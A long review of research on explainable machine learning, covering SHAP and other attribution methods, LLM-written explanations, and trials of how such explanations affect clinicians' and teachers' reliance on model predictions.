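The result depends on the reference input. When Kamalov used the average patient as the reference and also filled gaps with average values, the phantom share was exactly zero, because the filled-in values matched the reference and left no difference to credit. This made the explanation look clean without improving the classifier.

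Some phantom credit may be legitimate. A classifier that can detect a missing scan can use its absence as evidence if, for example, certain kinds of patients are less likely to have one. Kamalov concedes that his measure can't distinguish such credit from credit for invented values. When the credit is legitimate, labelling its bar "PET scan" would mislead a doctor, but the label "no PET scan" could be faithful.

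In a test of the link from SHAP values to text, four language models wrote 51,200 short reports for memory-clinic doctors. Three were small open models and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| | Three open models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tests reported as missing, without being told | 48% | 90% |
| Missing tests reported as missing, after being told | 88% | 88% |
| Claims that matched the direction of the SHAP value | 86–88% | at least 99.9% |
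| Correct about whether a missing test would change the prediction: | | |
| – free prose | 39% | 17% |
| – free prose, told which tests were missing | 27% | 6% |
| – fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| – fixed template, with claims checked by running the classifier | 69% | 99.9% |

The open models gave the correct direction in 86% to 88% of claims, but they made about nine such claims in each free-prose report, so more than half of those reports contained at least one error, such as saying that a result raised the risk when its SHAP value was negative. In a closer check of 50 reports by the open models, 27 had a claim with the wrong direction or a false fact about the patient, such as their sex. An automatic checker based on fixed rules flagged none of the 27. The closer check was not ideal, because a language model drafted the assessments and a single doctor confirmed them all.

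Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no errors of direction, so a good enough model can probably describe SHAP values correctly. But it did badly at judging whether getting a missing test result would change the prediction. SHAP values don't contain this information, so the models had to guess. The open models usually guessed that the test would matter, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually guessed that it wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always corrected its wrong guesses once the software ran the classifier with the restored result and sent false claims back for revision.

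This remedy works in a study because the hidden result exists. For a real patient without a PET scan, the software could run the classifier on several possible results and report which would change the prediction, but it couldn't determine which result the scan would show.

Telling the models which tests were missing sometimes caused the open models to list a test as missing when the patient had all of them. This never happened with a fixed template, where the model could write "none" in the field for missing tests.

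Errors in the SHAP values also carried over into the text. The more weight the values gave to missing tests, the more often the open models cited those tests as evidence, and the less often they described the available results correctly. A hospital therefore can't fix the problem just by buying a better language model.

Even if the SHAP values were accurate and the rationale described them accurately, the rationale would be the same for Model 1 and Model 2, so the teacher couldn't learn from it whether ending the absences would remove the flag.

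## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation may be useful even if it doesn't show what would happen if an input changed, such as a student's absences ending. A chart of SHAP values might lead a doctor to go back to a blood result they had overlooked, but it might also persuade them to accept a wrong prediction. Tests on the classifier alone can't show which happens more often, so researchers compare clinicians' decisions on cases with and without explanations.

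### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is how far the system influences what the person does. A doctor can distrust a tool but follow it because the ward is busy, or trust it but rarely change their mind, since it usually agrees with them.

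When the decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is 200 days along, sees that the model estimates 220, and settles on 210. The weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the sonographer had ignored the model and 1 if they had adopted its estimate.

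Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. For numerical estimates, Nicolson and colleagues define it as relying on the model when its estimate is better than the person's own and not relying on it when its estimate is worse. Under-reliance is failing to rely on a better estimate, and over-reliance is relying on a worse one.

A study of one of these says little about the others. Suppose a model says whether a finding is present on each of 100 X-rays and is right about 70 of them. A doctor accepts 80% of its advice, whether right or wrong. A persuasive explanation raises this to 90% for both kinds of advice. A revealing explanation leaves the doctor's response to right advice unchanged but exposes more of the errors:

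| | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 24 | 80 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 63 | 27 | 90 | 66 |
| Revealing explanation | 56 | 15 | 71 | 71 |

In a study that measured only how often the doctor accepts the model's advice, the persuasive explanation would look better, although the revealing one leads to more correct decisions. A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. The persuasive explanation adds four correct decisions because most of the advice is right, not because it helps the doctor tell right advice from wrong. If the model were right about only 30 of the X-rays, the same explanation would reduce the number of correct decisions from 38 to 34.

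### Ratings and acceptance

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation, with six cases for each version. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it included the clinical interpretation.

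Despite its title, the trial mainly measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the decisions were correct. It is good evidence that doctors prefer an explanation in clinical terms to a bare SHAP chart, but it can't distinguish an explanation that is merely persuasive from one that shows how the classifier reached its prediction. Acceptance was correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability, but that could happen with either kind of explanation.

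Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic medical centres: an attribution chart made by integrated gradients, a counterfactual and a rule. Their neural network predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each clinician saw all three explanations for each of five invented high-risk patients, and rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five features they considered most important for the patient's risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

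| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's own ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Attribution charts ranked first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize them. The differences were small. For trust, the adjusted difference was about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. When the clinicians gave each type of explanation an overall rating at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

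These figures also measure self-reported understanding. Nobody tested the clinicians' understanding by asking them to predict how the model's output would change if a patient's data changed. The charts expressed each feature's importance in standard deviations from the average importance, a unit that few clinicians had probably seen before. Some of the heart professionals Haas and colleagues interviewed had struggled even with a simpler SHAP chart.

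The changed rankings are hard to interpret because an explanation describes what the model used, while the clinicians were ranking what mattered for the patient. If a nurse ranks heart rate higher after seeing the chart, the model has influenced their view of the illness, which is an improvement only if the model's ranking reflects the illness better than the nurse's original one. Since every patient was at high risk, the study had no false alarms for clinicians to accept or reject.

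Physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow more standardised procedures, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 30 preferred an attribution chart with only the top few features.

Ratings can also depend more on the format than on the content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. When the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, so participants were probably responding to the text. Removing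 one feature and calculating SHAP values can give quite different accounts of a prediction, as the two invented models showed, but the participants' preference was not a judgement about which account was better.

### Heat maps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) is the largest experiment to test whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

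Each clinician judged two cases without AI to establish a baseline. They then saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased predictions, these highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians a chance to spot the fault.

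Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true benefit could be zero or large enough to matter, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model. The maps did show that something was wrong, so misleading explanations don't account for the weak result.

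### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Written explanations might work better than heat maps because they describe what the model supposedly found, while a heat map leaves the reader to work that out. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four set-ups: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The researchers told participants that each set-up used a different AI model, although all four used the same classifier.

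Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and a language component trained on radiology reports generated the text. This component received the classifier's finding as an input, so its text supported that finding whether or not the finding was right.

Over all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four set-ups, but this average combined two opposite effects. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were less accurate with text alone than with a heat map (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3). When the suggestion was right but the explanation contained many medical errors, they were more accurate with text alone than with the heat map (by 6.6 points) or with both (by 5.7). Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other set-ups. Text alone looks much like the persuasive explanation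 in the table above.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that text explanations lead to severe over-reliance. Their evidence is clearest when they compare text with the other explanations. They report a difference between adding text and showing the AI's suggestion alone for one group of cases. When the suggestion was wrong but radiologists had rated the explanation as comparatively correct, text made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the error.

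An explanation can be medically correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a white patch in the lower lung but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is a collapsed area of lung. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct medical information it contained. Medical correctness is separate from faithfulness and plausibility, since a true statement about the patient may have played no part in the prediction.

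When an explanation's correctness matched that of the AI's suggestion, participants who had both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who had the suggestion alone, and 7.1 points more accurate than those who had text alone. Kayser and colleagues take this as a reason to combine the two formats. But a doctor can't choose to see only the explanations that match, because the researchers needed radiologists to judge both the suggestion and the explanation to identify them. A hospital that already had those judgements would not need the AI's advice.

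The participants' preferences matched these results poorly. On average, they ranked text alone first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Explanations also slowed decisions, from an average of 36.0 seconds without one to 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both formats.

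### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each of them 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model first released in 2023:

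- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five against no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
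| Step-by-step reasoning against single diagnosis | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning against list of five | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

Only the comparison with the single diagnosis tests the effect of the explanation, and its interval only just excludes zero. The difference may also be partly due to GPT-4's accuracy, since it was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step but in only 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. That extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, even if the radiologists had ignored the reasoning.

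Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and found that radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still did better than those given a single diagnosis, with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer (interval 1.1 to 2.5). When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats, they found no significant benefit. They point out that this restriction removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

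They think the reasoning helped because radiologists could check it and override bad advice. Their own figures on how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's give this only partial support:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
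| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. The rate was 30.6% when radiologists saw a single diagnosis with a wrong explanation, so the step-by-step reasoning did not obviously help them catch errors. Radiologists who saw the steps also agreed with a right diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right. They would probably have done the opposite if they had been checking the steps carefully.

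The list of five looks harmful in the table, where doctors' answers matched wrong diagnoses up to 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others. However, GPT-4 made mistakes on different numbers of cases in the three formats. Its first choice in the list was wrong in seven cases, and its diagnosis after step-by-step reasoning was wrong in four, so some of the gap may come from those particular cases.

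GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists on this set, so almost anything that made doctors agree with it more often would raise their accuracy. The radiologists did not notice the difference between formats, since they rated all three kinds of help about equally useful.

### Differences between clinicians

The averages in these trials can hide large differences between people. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from 65 ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then saw a model's estimate, and then saw the estimate with an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images and marked the compared parts with heat maps.

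| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (standard deviation) | 23.5 days (4.3) | 15.7 days (6.6) | 14.3 days (4.2) |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate greatly reduced the error. None of the further changes in the last column was statistically significant, though with ten participants the study could have detected only a large effect.

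Participants agreed with the model about 70% of the time on average, but individuals differed widely. After seeing the explanations, one went from 49% agreement to 98% and another from 97% to 69%, while two agreed every time in both stages. Some participants' errors grew when they had explanations, and others' shrank. Nicolson and colleagues looked for a characteristic that would predict who would benefit, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, but found none that they could have known before the final stage.

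The participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly those whose error had fallen (rated helpfulness and change in error correlated at −0.74), so participants seem to have had some idea whether the explanations were helping. This is unusual. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier research on prescribing that found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

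Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their trust in the model did not rise and may have fallen. Their agreement that they distrusted the algorithm rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a change that was not quite significant. Some participants found that the model's comparisons did not match how they judged an image themselves.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so a participant who copied its estimates would have had an average error nearly five days lower than the group's with explanations. Under-reliance was roughly twice as common as over-reliance in the last stage, whereas over-reliance was the problem with Jabbour and colleagues' biased model. An explanation that increases reliance would help with the ultrasound model but harm patients with the biased one. The ultrasound task was unusual because sonographers normally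 measure the fetus and have no training in judging its age by eye.

### Explanations compared with advice alone

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, report that eight clinicians chose better insulin doses for 40 hospital patients in Shanghai when an AI system suggested a dose and explained it. The clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units with the AI's dose alone, and 0.89 units with the AI's dose and an explanation. The further improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant.

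A vendor could truthfully advertise the drop from 1.14 to 0.89 as the effect of its explainable system. To learn what the explanation adds, a hospital needs the figure in the middle. The table puts the results of four experiments in this form, using the standard model from Jabbour and colleagues and the step-by-step reasoning from Spitzer and colleagues:

| | No AI | AI advice alone | Advice and explanation |
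|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, gain in accuracy | – | +5.0 points | +12.2 points |
| Nicolson and colleagues, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| He and colleagues, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

The last column has the best result each time, so explanations may well bring a small average benefit when a model is fairly good. Only the difference in the radiology trial was statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret because of GPT-4's extra correct case. Kayser and colleagues, who did not test participants without AI, found no significant overall difference between advice with and without explanations.

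The order of the conditions probably also biases the two smallest experiments in favour of explanations. In the studies by Nicolson and colleagues and He and colleagues, participants worked through the same cases three times and saw the explanations last. He and colleagues left at least a week between rounds, but some of the improvement could still come from practice. Randomly assigning clinicians to separate groups, as in the radiology trial, avoids this problem but requires many more of them because people differ so much.

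Confidence rose more reliably than accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 10, the clinicians in He and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 7.18 without AI, 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation. Both junior and senior doctors became more confident, but only the junior doctors became significantly more accurate.

### Whether readers can notice an unfaithful explanation

All these experiments measure whether explanations help, but clinicians also need to know when to disbelieve one. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied an explanation's faithfulness separately from its agreement with medical knowledge. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students heat maps for models that supposedly distinguish pneumonia from pneumothorax. The researchers drew each map themselves to highlight either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area. Each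 map came with a faithfulness score, either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). They described the score as the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation's simple model gives the same output as the classifier, or a similar one.

Participants read that every model was 97% accurate and said whether they would recommend it, from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The table shows how much their answers changed on average:

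| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, high faithfulness score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, low faithfulness score | +1.11 | 0 |
| High instead of low faithfulness score, relevant area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High instead of low faithfulness score, irrelevant area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

The doctors responded strongly to whether the map matched what they knew, even when its score indicated that it misrepresented the model. One said they had considered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", but a map with a score of 0.05 is no evidence of what the model relied on. A clinician interviewed by Haas and colleagues reacted similarly to a SHAP chart, saying, "I would also expect NT-proBNP to be most relevant."

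The doctors may not have ignored the score entirely. The change of 0.82 narrowly missed the strict significance threshold that Han and colleagues needed because they ran 36 tests. It appeared only when the map highlighted the relevant area, which suggests that some doctors checked the anatomy before looking at the score.

Han and colleagues also conclude that people without expert knowledge base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is weaker, since none of the changes reported for the students was significant. It rests mainly on a butterfly task, for which the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarchs from females. The students then responded to the highlighted area, as the doctors had with X-rays, while the doctors, who could not judge it, paid more attention to the score. This at least suggests that the doctors' behaviour with X-rays came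 from knowing the subject rather than from anything particular to doctors.

The task was much easier in the experiment than it is in a hospital, because participants saw a score for how faithful each explanation was. Clinical software rarely shows such a score, and many doctors gave it little weight when they had it.

He and colleagues tested clinicians under conditions closer to normal. In ten cases, they shuffled the explanation so that each contribution was matched to the wrong feature, without telling the clinicians. The AI's recommended dose stayed the same. The earlier benefit, measured by a combination of accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. The article's text gives no effect size. The result still shows that clinicians read the explanations, since a bad one could make them use the same advice less well.

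The result with shuffled explanations doesn't show that clinicians can recognise an unfaithful explanation. Those explanations also contradicted medical knowledge, because experts had removed any item that could plausibly apply to a rare patient, and the clinicians may have reacted only to the contradictions. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps for biased predictions were also implausible, yet most of the harm remained.

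The system's normal explanations raise the opposite concern, that they may hide faults in the insulin model. He and colleagues asked specialists to criticise the explanations, then added medical rules to the regression that calculates each feature's contribution. The explanation's top ten features then included 80.6% of the specialists' own top features, up from 58.6%. The rules changed the explanations but not the insulin model. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down and their blood glucose had gone up. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense, so the researchers added a rule that made the contribution positive. If the insulin model did lower the dose for that combination, a doctor who sees only the new explanation can't detect the fault that the original revealed.

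A direct test would need pairs of explanations that experts find equally convincing, where only one in each pair passes a deletion or counterfactual test on the classifier. Researchers would show clinicians one explanation from each pair, without a score, and check whether they relied less on the unfaithful ones. None of the experiments above did this. There is little reason to expect clinicians to tell the difference from a single case, because nothing on the screen would let them check whether the explanation was faithful.

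A clinician who uses the same tool for months has more evidence for judging its explanations. If they repeatedly list low sodium as the main reason for a patient's predicted risk, and that risk hardly changes when the sodium returns to normal, the clinician has reason to doubt them, though other blood values will usually have changed too. Neither Kayser and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues followed clinicians over time, and both name this as a limitation.

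## Explaining predictions to teachers and schools

Teachers see the same students for months, so they often have a chance to notice that an explanation is wrong. Like doctors, they can also change whether the prediction comes true. A teacher who reads that a student is likely to fail may offer extra lessons, and if the lessons work, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Unlike a doctor, the teacher may also set and mark the tests that decide the result.

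### Warnings, essay scores and ratings of teaching

Models can score essays and rate teaching, as well as warn that a student may drop out or fail. In 2020, Boulanger and Kumar used SHAP to show how much each feature of a student's writing contributed to an essay's score. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues suggest in *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) that SHAP charts could link a model's scores to the marking criteria that teachers know.

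When a model scores essays, the person reading the explanation is often the student who wrote the essay. Suppose a chart shows that long sentences added 0.4 points to an essay's score. The student can write longer sentences next time, and the score may rise although the writing is no better. The student could learn this bad habit even from a chart that accurately shows how the model produced the score. Teachers whose lessons are rated by a model are also tempted to do whatever raises the rating, and they have a strong interest in contesting a low one.

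Conijn and colleagues tested explanations of automated essay scores on university students, comparing a written description of the whole model with a statement of its accuracy. Neither explains why a particular essay got its score. *Assessing Perceived Trust and Satisfaction with Multiple Explanation Techniques* (2023) summarises their result as showing that no single explanation suits everyone.

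### Rating a teacher's feedback

Bueno and colleagues studied ratings of teaching, using transcripts of elementary school maths lessons divided into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes. An expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7, where a high rating means that the teacher built on students' answers and pushed them to think further. Most ratings (81%) were between 3 and 5.

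The researchers trained eight fairly small language models from the BERT family on 4,775 segments and tested them on the other 1,230. They also gave nine larger, openly available language models a prompt that described the rating scale and included one example for each score.

They then selected the ten most important sentences in each test segment. For the trained models, they calculated a SHAP value for every sentence. For the prompted models, they supplied the transcript and a score, and asked for the numbers of the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. They deleted the selected sentences one by one and had the model rate the segment again after each deletion. The table shows some of the results. A positive change means that the rating fell.

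| | Average error | Standard deviation of ratings | Change per selected sentence | Change per random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every segment | 0.96 | 0 | – | – |
| DeBERTa V3 large (trained) | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| BERT large (trained) | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| Mistral Small (prompted) | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen3 235B (prompted) | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |

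SHAP and the prompted models rarely selected the same sentences. Bueno and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, and got an average of 0.085. For two lists of ten, that is between one and two shared sentences. In a segment of 200 sentences, two random lists of ten would share one sentence about half the time, so the agreement was probably better than chance, but only slightly. Both methods mostly selected the teacher's sentences (74.0% for SHAP and 79.5% for the prompted models), which is unsurprising because teachers spoke 69.9% of all sentences.

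### Testing the case for SHAP

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are substantially more faithful than the language models' selections. Their figures support a narrower claim.

When each model rated segments without its own selected sentences, the ratings from Qwen3 235B, a prompted model, changed the most. Deleting ten sentences lowered its rating by an average of 0.39 points, compared with 0.33 for BERT large, the most sensitive of the trained models. Averaged over all the models in each group, the change per sentence was practically the same, at 0.018 with SHAP and 0.017 with the language models' own selections.

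A fairer comparison would account for how much each model's ratings vary. BERT large's fall of 0.33 is about 80% of a standard deviation, while Qwen3 235B's fall of 0.39 is about a third of one. On that measure, most of the trained models did better than any of the prompted ones. The published changes are also averages, so rises and falls cancel out. If some selected sentences had raised a rating and others had lowered it, deleting them could leave the average change near zero even though every sentence mattered.

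The larger problem is that the two methods explained different models. Bueno and colleagues never calculated SHAP values for the prompted models, so a difference between the groups could come from the models rather than the explanations. For example, the trained models give ratings with decimals, but the prompt requires whole numbers. A prompted model's rating of a segment therefore either stays the same or changes by at least a point, which may partly explain why the researchers found its responses to deletion unstable.

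They did compare both methods on the trained models. Deleting the sentences that the language models had selected changed the trained models' ratings much less than deleting those with high SHAP values. This is good evidence that SHAP describes the trained models better, but the comparison was rather uneven because the SHAP software could run the trained model as often as needed, while the language models were given only a transcript and a score.

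The prompt also attributed the score to an expert, although a model had predicted it. The language models were therefore choosing sentences to justify what they had been told was a human's rating. Nobody asked them what had influenced their own ratings, so the results reveal little about whether they could have identified those influences.

In the other direction, deleting the sentence with the highest SHAP value often changed a prompted model's rating substantially, while further deletions changed it little. Bueno and colleagues infer that SHAP finds sentences that matter to both kinds of model. They may be right, but they report random deletions only as an average over the whole series, so readers can't tell whether a random first deletion would have changed the rating by a similar amount.

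### A faithful explanation of a weak model

The best trained model had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as giving every segment the median rating. Its squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, was only about 3% lower than that of a constant guess. On this scale, a guess made without reading the transcript is typically within about one point of the expert's rating. Bueno and colleagues describe the trained models' numerical performance as strong because the models' ratings are typically that close too.

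Perhaps no model could do much better. Experts may disagree about the same lesson, in which case part of the error is noise in the ratings. Only one expert rated each segment, so the data can't show whether this is the case.

The best model's ratings averaged 4.14 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Deleting the ten sentences with the highest SHAP values lowered them by an average of 0.05 points. A teacher who asks why a lesson received a 4.1 should be told that the model gives nearly every lesson about that rating. A chart of ten sentences would not show this, even if it accurately explained the lesson's small difference from the average.

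In the paper's examples, SHAP picked out the sentences "1, 2, 3." and "635." The language models picked out "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." Most teachers would find the polygon sentence a far better example of feedback. That makes it a more plausible explanation but not a more faithful one, because a trained model may have responded to "635."

A faithful explanation of a weak model is still useful to its developer, who can see that the model reacts to sentences with no obvious connection to feedback. It is of little use to a teacher who wants to teach better. A list of interesting moments chosen by a language model might help the teacher more, as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the score. A school district considering such a model should compare it with a constant guess before looking at any explanations.

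### What educators made of LIME and SHAP

Student-success models can be considerably more accurate, but it is hard to know which explanation of their predictions to believe. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict which students would pass nine courses from EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Seven were online courses open to anyone, and in the other two, students watched the lectures before class. The models used 110 features of students' weekly behaviour, such as how early they started a quiz or how often they paused a video.

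The researchers ran LIME and SHAP on 100 students per course, half of whom had passed, and averaged the results. The two methods gave very different lists of important features for the same course, and sometimes disagreed on whether a feature counted for or against a prediction of passing. In one pair of courses, starting quizzes early counted in favour under LIME and against under SHAP. Some of the disagreement comes from the settings, because LIME could use only ten features per student while SHAP spread small values over many. Swamy and colleagues found in 2022 that the choice of explanation method affected the results more than the choice of course did.

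They then interviewed 26 university teachers of science and technology subjects, using the first five interviews to improve the procedure. Each of the remaining 21 saw charts for two courses. There were three unlabelled charts per course: one from LIME, one from SHAP and one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. The teachers chose the chart they trusted most. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

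| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, lectures before class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 12 |

Teachers chose the wrong chart 12 times out of 42, compared with an expected 14 if they had picked at random. They had experience teaching such courses and could compare the wrong chart side by side with two genuine ones. A schoolteacher who sees a single chart on a dashboard has less information to judge it by.

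Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both of their courses. Swamy and colleagues think the teachers trusted whichever chart matched what they already believed. That would fit with the doctors who judged heat maps by anatomy, but the evidence here is weak. The features that teachers named as most important before seeing any charts agreed with the chart they later chose in only about 26% of cases.

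The researchers did not test LIME or SHAP against the models, so the study doesn't show which deserved more trust. The charts also showed averages over many students. Swamy and colleagues suggest that explanations for individual students might work better, and several teachers asked for more detail of that kind.

After choosing, the teachers saw which features differed most in importance between their two courses, and 18 of the 21 thought of at least one way to improve a course. They suggested shorter videos, a different order of topics, or easier questions before the hard ones. Swamy and colleagues regard this as a sign that the explanations are useful. But experienced teachers can usually think of an improvement to a course, and several of these ideas would be reasonable whatever the charts had shown. The study had no comparison group of teachers working without the charts.

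### Combining SHAP with counterfactuals

One response to such disagreements is to act only on what two methods agree on. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, tried this with 244 student records from a computer science course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Their model takes a student's scores in order, from the first lab exercise to the final exam, and predicts whether the student will finish with at least a C. They tested it on the 67 students in the last of four semesters. After 24 of the 42 scores, it flagged 20 students as likely to finish below a C. Nineteen of them did, as did five others the model had missed.

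For each student, the researchers calculated SHAP values and also used DiCE, a program that searches for small changes to the scores that would reverse the prediction. An instructor would use the two together as follows:

- If both methods name some of the same assessments for a student, direct the help at those.
- If they have none in common, choose between the SHAP chart, which describes the current prediction, and the counterfactual, which describes what would change it.
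- In the second case, the instructor can also check the choice against a list of assessments that mattered for the whole class.

Across the class, both methods gave high ranks to the first four homework assignments and the sixth. For individual students, they agreed less as the semester went on. By the end, when the model had the most information, the two methods put almost no assessment in the same position, and the correlation between their rankings was only about 0.2.

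When two methods agree on a feature, Lu and colleagues treat this as a reason for more confidence in the feature, but not as evidence that it causes success, since the methods can agree because of the same pattern in the data. Scores on related homework tend to rise and fall together, which could easily produce such a pattern.

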